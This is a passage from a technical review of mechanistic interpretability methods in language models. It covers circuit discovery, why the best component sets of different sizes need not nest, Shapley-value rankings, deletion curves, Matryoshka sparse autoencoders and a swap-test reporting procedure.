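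In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) solve a separate optimisation problem for each circuit size. Their integer program has a variable for each edge, which is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses at most k edges to maximise their total score. Every node in the circuit except the input must have an incoming edge, and every node except the output must have an outgoing one. Because the graph has no cycles, these constraints ensure that every chosen edge lies on a path from the input to the output. Since each k is solved separately, a smaller circuit need not be contained in a larger one.

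Other methods learn which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues train a mask that turns edges on or off, optimising it to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while using few edges. Masks trained separately at different sparsities need not nest either, because each run can select different edges. Ranking the edges by their values in a single trained mask would give nested sets again.

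| Selection rule | Result for two edges in the example | Score without dead ends | Nested circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-n | direct edge and one edge through M | 4 | yes |
| Growth from the output | direct edge and the edge from M to the output | 4 | yes |
| Whole routes | none (sizes 1 and 3 only) | – | yes |
| Integer program for each size | both edges through M | 6 | not necessarily |
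| Mask for each sparsity | both edges through M, if training finds the optimum | 6 | not necessarily |

Unlike two-stage methods, the older method ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing each edge whose ablation changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Each decision depends on the edges already removed, so the circuit found with a higher threshold may not be a subset of the one found with a lower threshold.

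Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared ACDC's circuits with equally large sets of the edges that EAP-IG scored highest. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task that required copying a word from an earlier sequence. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while the top EAP-IG edges recovered 2% to 15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that independently ranked edges may not connect. ACDC also measures each edge given the edges it has already removed, so connectivity may not explain the whole difference.

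### Higher totals, little gain in faithfulness

Nikankin and colleagues tested the integer program on part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The next table compares the program with growth from the output, using the same EAP-IG scores and the benchmark's validation data. The tasks are the name task, multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and easy school science questions (ARC-E).

| Task and model | CMD, growth | CMD, integer program | CPR, growth | CPR, integer program |
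|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.930 | 2.915 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.255 | 2.193 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.441 | 5.349 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.242 | 1.384 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.822 | 1.824 |
| ARC-E, Gemma-2 2B | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.922 | 1.920 |

The integer program had the better (lower) CMD in three of six cases and the better (higher) CPR in two. In early experiments, it reached much higher total scores than growth from the output, as designed, but this didn't make the circuits much more faithful.

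Nikankin and colleagues also tried two other changes. For CPR, they recalculated the scores on ten resamples of the data and discarded edges with unreliable scores. For CMD, they reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. On the benchmark's public test data, the integer program combined with one of these changes beat the original method in four of six cases on each measure. The largest relative gain was in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on the name task, from 2.266 to 2.509.

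The integer program probably didn't cause that gain. On the validation data for the same case, discarding unreliable edges without the integer program raised CPR from 2.255 to 2.620, and adding the program lowered it to 2.589. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, reserving places for positive edges lowered CMD from 0.0411 to 0.0221 with the original growth rule, but only to 0.0370 with the integer program.

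The researchers blame the scores, which may not reflect the edges' true importance. An exact solver finds the edges with the best total score, even if the scores are wrong. Across the ten resamples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the name task had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

Even accurate scores for single edges might not be enough, because adding them up ignores interactions between edges. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from effects measured by patching each edge individually. On the name task, these circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits from gradient estimates levelled off around 0.6. But on a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, one version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, and the circuits built from measured effects fell far short. Hanna and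 colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that lower performance, so its higher faithfulness doesn't prove that it explains the model better.

Harmful edges also complicate CMD, for which the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score. This ranking can fill a small circuit with harmful edges and push its faithfulness far below 1. Nikankin and colleagues responded by changing the selection rule. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) instead criticises CMD for penalising methods when they correctly identify harmful components.

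Nikankin and colleagues' results show that solving each size exactly gained little on this benchmark. But they did not report how much their circuits for successive sizes overlapped, so we can't tell from the results how often the best circuits nest.

### Minimal and minimum circuits

Many researchers want the smallest faithful circuit instead of the best one of a given size. A circuit is minimal if removing any one or more of its components makes it unfaithful. It is minimum if no faithful circuit is smaller.

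*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the difference with a model of six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model combines its components' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the full model outputs x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂ and neither member does so alone, so it is minimal. But {v₁} is the only minimum circuit. Checking single removals isn't enough to show that a circuit is minimal. Removing any one component from {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks it, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves {v₁}, which is faithful.

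In the same example, the best sets of sizes 1, 2 and 3 cannot be nested. A set has value 1 if it is faithful and 0 otherwise. The best single component is v₁, and the only faithful pair that contains it is {v₁, v₆}. Several triples are faithful, including {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but none contains {v₁, v₆}.

If faithfulness is a yes-or-no test and the test is monotone, a chain of best sets can pass through any minimum circuit. All smaller sets are unfaithful and therefore tie, and all larger sets that contain the minimum circuit stay faithful. So when adding edges never reduces faithfulness, nesting can fail only if faithfulness is a matter of degree.

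Finding a minimum circuit is much harder than finding a minimal one. With a monotone test, a single pass that tries to remove each component in turn finds a minimal circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many basic questions about circuits in multi-layer networks are intractable, even to approximate. They therefore proposed a weaker goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one component is indispensable. A binary search can find one with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

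*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies a related problem for input features instead of circuits. The problem is to decide whether some k features of an input are enough to fix a network's answer, whatever values the other features take. For a single linear unit with a threshold, it is enough to rank the features by importance and check the top k. For multi-layer networks, even checking one given set is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether a small enough set exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. No known efficient method works for every multi-layer network.

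*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a way to find minimum circuits in small networks when the test is monotone. It uses blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full model makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. Otherwise the circuit would still be intact after that set was removed, and by monotonicity the remaining model would be faithful too. A minimum circuit is therefore a smallest set that contains a member of each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {P, Q}, {Q, R} and all sets that contain either, then {Q} is the minimum circuit.

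The algorithm starts with the smallest blocking sets and finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set is faithful, it is a minimum circuit. Otherwise, the algorithm adds larger blocking sets and tries again. In tests on small image classifiers, with blocking sets of up to three components, some circuits from the ordinary one-at-a-time search matched this lower bound on size, which proves that they were minimum.

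The study also used verification software to prove that circuits stay close to the model over a continuous range of inputs, not just at sampled points. Of the circuits selected by sampling, 9.5% to 46.5% passed this test, depending on the dataset. When the researchers used the software during the search, every circuit passed, and the circuits were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons, and the search time rose from 0.3 seconds to about ten minutes. Verification tools can't yet handle the largest models.

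Researchers studying language models often report how many top-ranked edges they need to reach a chosen level of faithfulness. This number is only an upper bound on the size of a minimum circuit, and comparisons between models can depend on the chosen level. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared a standard and a robust version of GPT-2 small on the name task. Both had further training on the same text, but only the robust version was trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs.

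| Faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 95%, the standard model needed about half of its edges. A circuit that didn't have to take edges in this ranked order might have needed far fewer.

### Different circuits of the same size

Several circuits of the same size may work equally well, but that doesn't determine whether the best circuits of different sizes nest. In the example with the direct edge, each size has only one best circuit, yet these circuits don't nest. If a network had 100 edges with equal, additive scores and no connectivity requirement, every set of ten edges would tie for best, and the best sets of different sizes could be nested in many ways. Finding two very different circuits for a task, like Yavuz's disjoint groups of neurons, therefore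 doesn't show that nesting fails.

Research on non-uniqueness began with small networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed every valid explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, and often several interpretations of the same circuit. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

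In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to find one circuit for the name task, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

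This overlap is very small, but the test was lenient. A circuit passed on a prompt if it made the right name more likely than the wrong one, so two circuits with perfect accuracy could still differ in how much more likely they made it. The choice of measure also affected Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method. When Chen and colleagues trained its masks on the name task alone, the least similar pair of circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 6.4%. The lowest overlap was 34% when they trained the masks to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

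Twenty circuits for the name task averaged about 930 edges each, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched them exhaustively and found a three-edge route, from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, that gave 86.7%. Removing any one of these three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Ranking edges by the accuracy lost when each is removed alone would therefore make these three look unimportant, like the redundant pair in the earlier toy network.

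Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with prompts made of rarer or more common words. They measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits. Circuits from different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. But circuits extracted repeatedly from fresh samples in the same range overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39.

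The differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on that range. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a group of interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the data can determine which of several similar edges it keeps.

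### How near-ties can hide nesting

Near-ties can also make circuits of different sizes look unrelated even when the best circuits nest. Suppose a task consists of many separate jobs, and each job needs one of two equally good edges. The best 10-edge circuit covers the 10 most important jobs, and the best 12-edge circuit covers those and two more. The best circuits nest because a researcher can keep the same edge for each job as the circuit grows.

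Suppose that a separate search at each size picks one of the two edges at random for every job. The ten-edge and 12-edge circuits will typically share five of their 17 distinct edges, an overlap of 29%. With four equally good edges for each job, the overlap will be about 13%. The two circuits will look like different mechanisms, although they do the same jobs and the best circuits nest perfectly.

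Repeating the search at one size shows how much circuits differ because of random choices alone. If either of two edges can do each job, two ten-edge circuits would share five of their 15 distinct edges, or 33%, so most of the mismatch between sizes comes from the random choices.

High overlap with a known circuit can also mislead, because the new circuit may still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues used simple attribution scores to find the smallest circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for the name task. The new circuit's faithfulness was zero. They note that a single edge, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, can be crucial.

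A better test of nesting is to fix the ten-edge circuit, add the best two edges, and compare its performance with that of the best 12-edge circuit from an unrestricted search. In the example with interchangeable edges, the two circuits would perform equally well. In the example with the direct edge and the route through M, adding an edge to the best one-edge circuit gives a score of at most 4, while the best two-edge circuit scores 6. If several ten-edge circuits are nearly tied, the researcher has to test each of them. No study appears to have run this test on circuits in a language model.

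## What a ranking of components can and cannot claim

The failures of nesting lead to a short argument against describing a network with a single ranking:

1. A ranking offers its first k components as the answer for every k.
2. Readers take "the k most important components" to mean the best k-set.
3. The best k-sets need not nest.
4. So no ranking need be right at every size, whatever method produced it.

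The argument is valid, because the prefixes of an ordering always nest, even when the best sets don't. But a particular ranking may still give the best set of the size a researcher cares about, and the argument doesn't affect someone who uses a ranking only to decide which heads to inspect first.

### Objections to the argument

Some researchers use a ranking to claim only that each component near the top has a large effect on its own. Measuring each component's effect separately is enough to support that claim, whether or not the most important sets are nested. Others state a goal that depends on joint effects. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* aims to find the k heads that lower performance most when ablated together, and then selects the k heads with the largest additive scores. These two sets are guaranteed to match only if interactions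 between heads are too small to change which set is best.

The same study shows that a top k also depends on which components the researchers exclude. Ablating one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 77 points. Ablating any of the study's lists of five mathematics heads did less damage. The researchers excluded this head, along with two similar ones, because ablating it also harms most other tasks. That makes sense for finding heads specific to mathematics, but it means the five they report are not the five heads in the model whose ablation does the most damage.

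Another objection is that a ranking can narrowly miss the best set and still be good enough. The bounds on a single ordering guarantee this only for some tasks, so researchers have to measure it. The next table uses results from the same study to compare five heads chosen greedily in Llama-3.1-8B with the five that have the highest individual scores.

| Capability | Drop in points, greedy | Drop in points, single scores | Heads in common |
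|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 3 |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 1 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 2 |

Ablating the single-score lists did about 85% as much damage as ablating the greedy ones on mathematics and code, but only about 70% as much on swearing and rhyming. Greedy search may have missed the best sets, so the true shortfalls could be larger. The swearing figures come from only 12 prompts.

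Even a near-optimal list shows only how much damage ablating its heads does, not which heads belong on it. The swearing lists show that ablating five heads can remove most of the model's swearing, but they don't identify five "swearing heads". A third list, built from scores fitted to random group ablations, did 85.4 points of damage, almost as much as the greedy list, yet the two share only their first head. Ablating that head alone does 81.8 points of damage, so many other heads could probably fill the remaining four places.

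A third objection is that the best sets may fail to nest only because of measurement noise. That is a good reason to doubt a narrow failure, but noise also makes the ranking less reliable. If the data can't separate the fifth head from the sixth, a cutoff between them is unjustified. In the mathematics test, raising the number of random ablations used to fit the scores from 100 to 300 increased the damage from ablating the top five heads from 40.6 to 52.4 points, so some of the heads selected with fewer ablations were probably there by chance.

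### What the scores measure

A single-ablation score measures only the effect of removing one component from the intact model. Scores fitted to group ablations average a component's effect over many groups. For the mathematics task, the compressed sensing study ablated random groups of about 2% of the 1,024 heads, or roughly 20 at a time, and fitted a linear model with one coefficient per head. With enough runs and no penalty on the coefficients, a head's coefficient would approach the average effect of ablating it alongside a random group of others. (The study does use a penalty, which sets most small coefficients to zero.) The scores therefore depend on group size, and a head with a backup scores higher if the groups often include the backup.

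The Shapley value averages over sets of every size. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For component i out of a set N of n components, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the same as ablating the components one at a time in every possible order and averaging the damage that i adds. For the three-component table from earlier, the six orders give these values:

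| Order of ablation | Added by X | Added by Y | Added by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| X, Z, Y | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y, X, Z | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Y, Z, X | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Z, X, Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z, Y, X | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Components X, Y and Z all have a Shapley value of 4, although X is the most damaging single component and {Y, Z} is the most damaging pair. However the tie is broken, the ranking cannot have both X in first place and Y and Z in the top two.

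A Shapley ranking can also be wrong when the best sets do nest. In the redundant toy network, neurons a and b duplicate each other. If we lower c's weight to 0.4, the output is y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each for a and b and 0.4 for c. Keeping the top two neurons, a and b, gives an output of 1, while keeping a and c gives 1.4. Adding neurons in the order a, c, b gives the best set at every size, but the Shapley ranking puts c last.

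The Shapley value is also the same for damage and retention. If we add components to an empty model one at a time and then ablate them in reverse order, each ablation removes exactly what that component added, so a component's average effect over all orders is the same in both cases. But the best ranking for damage can differ from the best ranking for retention, as it does in this network.

*MinShap* (2026) gives an example with input features instead of network components. Three features form a chain in which each is the one before plus random noise, and the quantity to predict is the third feature plus more noise. The third feature alone is enough for the best possible prediction. The features' Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, in order. The first two are positive because each can improve the prediction when the third is missing. Keeping every feature with a positive value would therefore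 keep two unnecessary ones. *MinShap* concludes that ranking features by Shapley value can't recover the best subset in general.

Other critics have found similar problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a non-additive model in which every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), features irrelevant to a prediction can rank above relevant ones. Defenders of the Shapley value often point out that only it satisfies a certain list of axioms. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that those axioms were meant for dividing winnings, and that it isn't clear why importance should be additive or depend on every possible submodel.

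This last criticism is especially strong for language models. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of S, so for a model with 1,024 heads, half of the weight falls on cases where at least half of the heads are already off. A model in that state may produce nothing useful, and a head's effect there reveals little about the head's role in the working model.

### Agreement between rankings

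Some scores predict single ablations very well. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, estimated from ordinary runs how strongly each component's output influences later attention heads or MLPs. They then removed that output from what the later heads or MLPs read and measured the rise in perplexity. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two within a layer averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

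These correlations support using the scores in place of single ablations, but they don't test joint ablations. The researchers also chose five components per layer to cover the whole range of scores, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among components with similar scores near a cutoff. They also warn that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit on the name task and kept most of it on similar prompts where no name was repeated. Heads from the known circuit lost much more of their credit, so the first-layer components were making a roughly constant contribution rather than doing the task.

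Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, as an older comparison shows. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) applied six ranking methods to BERT and two similar models in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons. But in their results for parts of speech in BERT, no method's average overlap with the others was above 0.27, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 42% of their neurons. The averages include the weaker methods, which probably explains some of the difference.

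The method with the least overlap, 0.09 compared with 0.02 by chance, was the only one that chose neurons greedily, scoring each by what it added to those already chosen. The method also assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, so the low overlap may not be due to the greedy search. Still, methods that ignore joint effects can agree and all miss the same redundancy. Fan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of quality because there is no ground truth, and they note that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept.

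Agreement between methods also tends to fall further down the list. In the compressed sensing study, fitted scores from 300 runs recovered 67% of the top two mathematics heads by single score, 53% of the top five and 27% of the top ten. The researchers explain that two heads account for most of the effect, and that methods are less likely to agree on the rest. A reader can therefore have some confidence in the first two places on such a list, but not in the tenth.

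### Deletion curves

Researchers often test a ranking with a deletion curve. They ablate the components cumulatively, starting from the top, and plot performance against the number ablated. If performance falls quickly, the components near the top are ones whose removal hurts performance. An insertion curve plots performance as components are restored in ranked order.

The curve measures only the sets that this one ordering produces. With 12 neurons, these are 12 of the 4,095 possible non-empty sets. A steep curve therefore can't show that any of its sets is the best of its size. Two very different orderings can also score the same, as in the three-component table:

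| Sets ablated | Damage at size 1 | Damage at size 2 | Damage at size 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First k of X, Y, Z | 6 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| First k of X, Z, Y | 6 | 8 | 12 | 26 |
| First k of Y, Z, X | 5 | 9 | 12 | 26 |
| Best set at each size | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 |

The total corresponds to the area researchers use to summarise a curve. The orderings that start with X and with Y tie at 26. No ordering reaches 27, because the best sets don't nest.

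A test on input tokens shows how this can happen. *Every Component Is a Lookup* compared its token ranking with one from an older method, Information Flow Routes. The researchers deleted tokens in order from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. The areas were 0.085 and 0.084, against about zero for a random ranking. But the two methods measure different things. On prompts with three different names, the older method gave a name 7.2% of the credit whether the model was predicting that name or another. The new method gave it 23.9% when the model was predicting that name and 8.7% when it was predicting another.

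An area can also hide what happens at individual sizes. In the compressed sensing study, ablating the swearing heads in ranked order caused damage of 81.8, 75.0, 90.1, 95.3 and 85.4 points with one to five heads, so ablating the first four did more damage than ablating all five. In circuit research, the two measures based on area also leave some circuit sizes untested. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark approximates the area from a limited number of sizes.

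Random sets of the same size are a useful baseline for a ranking. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ranked attention heads in two ways and zeroed the first k for every k up to half of all heads, with five random selections at each size. Such a baseline can show that a ranking is informative only at some sizes. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-4B pass its stored attention data to another copy, which could also see the question. They kept only the highest-ranked of the data's 288 groups. With the top 50 groups, the receiving model solved 87.6% of the school mathematics problems, against 60.5% with 50 random groups. With ten groups, ranked and random selections did about equally well. Neither study's baseline rules out a much better set of the same size, because a few random draws are unlikely to include it.

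### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to report a separate set for each size, so readers can see where a component drops out as the sets grow. This requires a new search at every size, and the search is exact only for small pools, such as a dozen neurons or groups of layers. Reporting a single best set can also leave out components that would do equally well. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that if two features make identical contributions to every set, swapping one for the other in a best set gives another best set. A report should therefore list known substitutes.

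Researchers can also count how often each component appears in the best sets of different sizes, without further measurements. A component that appears at every size is a safer finding than one that appears once. But sorting components by these counts just produces another ranking. In the network dismantling experiment described earlier, the nodes that appeared most often in good sets made a poor set together.

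Reporting pairwise interactions would help readers spot redundancy and synergy. Measuring every pair of 1,024 heads would take 523,776 runs, but the top 20 heads form only 190 pairs. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) instead estimate the strongest interactions from ablations of random groups. *SPEX* studies input features, and its estimates predicted the effect of removing features from long inputs better than individual feature scores did. *ProxySPEX* used the approach to choose which heads of Llama-3.1-8B to keep for a history exam, and the pruned model was more accurate than one whose heads were chosen by additive scores.

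Modelling interactions mattered less for finding a few heads whose ablation lowers accuracy. The compressed sensing study compared its additive scores with *ProxySPEX* on school mathematics. Ablating the top five heads lowered accuracy by 41.1 points with the additive scores and by 41.9 with *ProxySPEX*. The additive method used 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads, while *ProxySPEX* used 500 runs to search 96. Interactions probably mattered more for pruning because it ablates many heads at once, so more of them can interact. A researcher who reports only five heads to ablate may do well with fitted additive scores, which need fewer runs than scoring every head individually.

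If a single ordering is necessary, researchers can choose it for the quality of all its prefixes. This is the aim of subset-based attribution, a method for explaining which parts of an input a model relied on. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the target as the ordering that maximises

F(S₁) + F(S₂) + … + F(Sₙ),

where Sᵣ is the first r parts of the ordering and F is the value of a set. For the damage in the three-component table, the maximum is the total of 26 above. The sum treats every size equally, so someone who cares only about small sets should add up only the first few terms. The best ordering also depends on the measure. X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X have equal totals, but the first comes closer to the best set at its worst size.

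In practice, researchers approximate this ordering with greedy search. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into regions and builds the ordering from both ends, adding important regions at the front and unimportant ones at the back. For 49 regions this takes 805 evaluations, compared with 1,225 for ordinary greedy search. The paper reports average improvements of 36.3% on insertion tests and 39.6% on deletion tests. Some improvement is expected, because the method searches for good prefixes and these tests measure prefixes. The paper doesn't assume that F is submodular or monotone, so the greedy bounds don't apply. Ordinary greedy search would take 524,800 evaluations to order all 1,024 heads of a language model.

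### Training features so that prefixes work

The remedies so far take a network's components as given. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders can instead shape the features so that the first k work well together. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, learns to reconstruct the model's activations from several prefixes of its feature list at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, minimise

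Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

plus an auxiliary term, where x is the activation vector, x̂ₘ is its reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum covers a few chosen values of m. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, they used 65,536 features and cutoffs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The early features have to be useful on their own, so they tend to capture general concepts. In ordinary autoencoders, features for general concepts often have gaps. For example, a feature for female names may stop responding to "Lily" because a more specific feature covers that name. On a test of such gaps using first letters of words, the Matryoshka autoencoder had a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard one. But it explained 70% of the variance in activations instead of 72%, and training with five cutoffs took about 50% longer. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)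 reports a smaller increase for a similar design, with each training step taking about 25% longer than usual.

Bussmann and colleagues also compared prefixes with autoencoders trained separately at each size, from 2,304 to 36,864 features. The separate autoencoders explained more of the variance. This resembles comparing the prefixes of an ordering with the best set at each size, and again requiring the sets to nest makes the result worse. But training may not find the best features of either kind, so the comparison measures the loss only roughly.

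*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a simpler case, a linear autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input from only its first k directions, with k varying at random during training. If the directions are at right angles, it learns the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, in order from largest to smallest. The best k directions for reconstruction include the best k−1, so nesting them does not make reconstruction worse. Sparse autoencoders are not linear and have no such guarantee. *SAE++* (2026) analyses the mismatch that can arise when the same early features have to be used at every level.

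Ablation tests are still necessary after training for good prefixes. Bussmann and colleagues trained for five cutoffs, so a feature's position between two cutoffs carries little information. Because the training also rewards accurate reconstruction of activations, the first 2,048 features need not be the ones that matter most for a particular task. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that features within a prefix can still be redundant, and redundancy can stop the best sets for ablation from nesting.

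### A reporting procedure

A researcher can check a top k before reporting it without an exhaustive search, mainly by using a swap test. The test replaces one member of the set with a component from outside it and measures the joint effect again. In the three-component table, replacing X with Z in the score prefix {X, Y} gives the most damaging pair.

Results for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that such tests can succeed on real rankings. Ablating the first two heads on the fitted list of five lowered accuracy by 30.7 points. Ablating another pair from the list, L16H21 and L15H13, lowered it by 35 points. If both figures come from the same test questions, the first two heads are not the best pair on the list.

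A set that passes every swap test may not be the most damaging set of its size. Suppose ablating neuron a or b alone does no damage, but ablating both does 1 unit. Two other neurons, p and q, add 0.4 units each. Ablating {p, q} does 0.8 units of damage, and any single swap lowers this to 0.4, but ablating {a, b} does 1. Getting from {p, q} to {a, b} without passing through a less damaging set requires swapping both neurons at once.

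The following steps combine swap tests with resampling:

1. State the task (damage, pruning or retention), the data, the performance measure, the replacement value and the pool of components. List any components left out of the pool and the reason.
2. Say what the scores measure, such as single ablations in the intact model, an average over random groups or an average over all sets.
3. Choose a few sizes in advance. At each one, ablate or keep the first k components together, and compare the result with the sum of their scores and with random sets of size k.
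4. At each size, try swapping every member for each of the next 20 components in the ranking. For a small pool, test every set instead.
5. Measure the original set and the best few rivals on new inputs. The best of many swaps will often look better than it is, because the search also selects for lucky noise.
6. Resample these inputs many times and compare the sets on the same sample each time. Report how often each set wins. If the researcher has saved the loss for every input, this takes no further model runs.
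7. If a rival reliably wins, report a separate set for that size. If several sets are too close to separate, report them as tied and list the components they share.

With sizes 1, 2, 5 and 10, the swap tests take 360 evaluations, about a third as many as scoring all 1,024 heads once. They can still miss components with low single scores but large joint effects, such as backup heads, because these may not be among the next 20. The tests could find them if the candidates also included some random components, or some that scored higher once the top heads were removed.

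If no single swap with another candidate head reliably increases the damage on new inputs, the researcher can report that result, along with the damage from ablating the five heads together. To call them the five most important heads, the researcher would also have to rule out sets that differ from this one by two or more heads.
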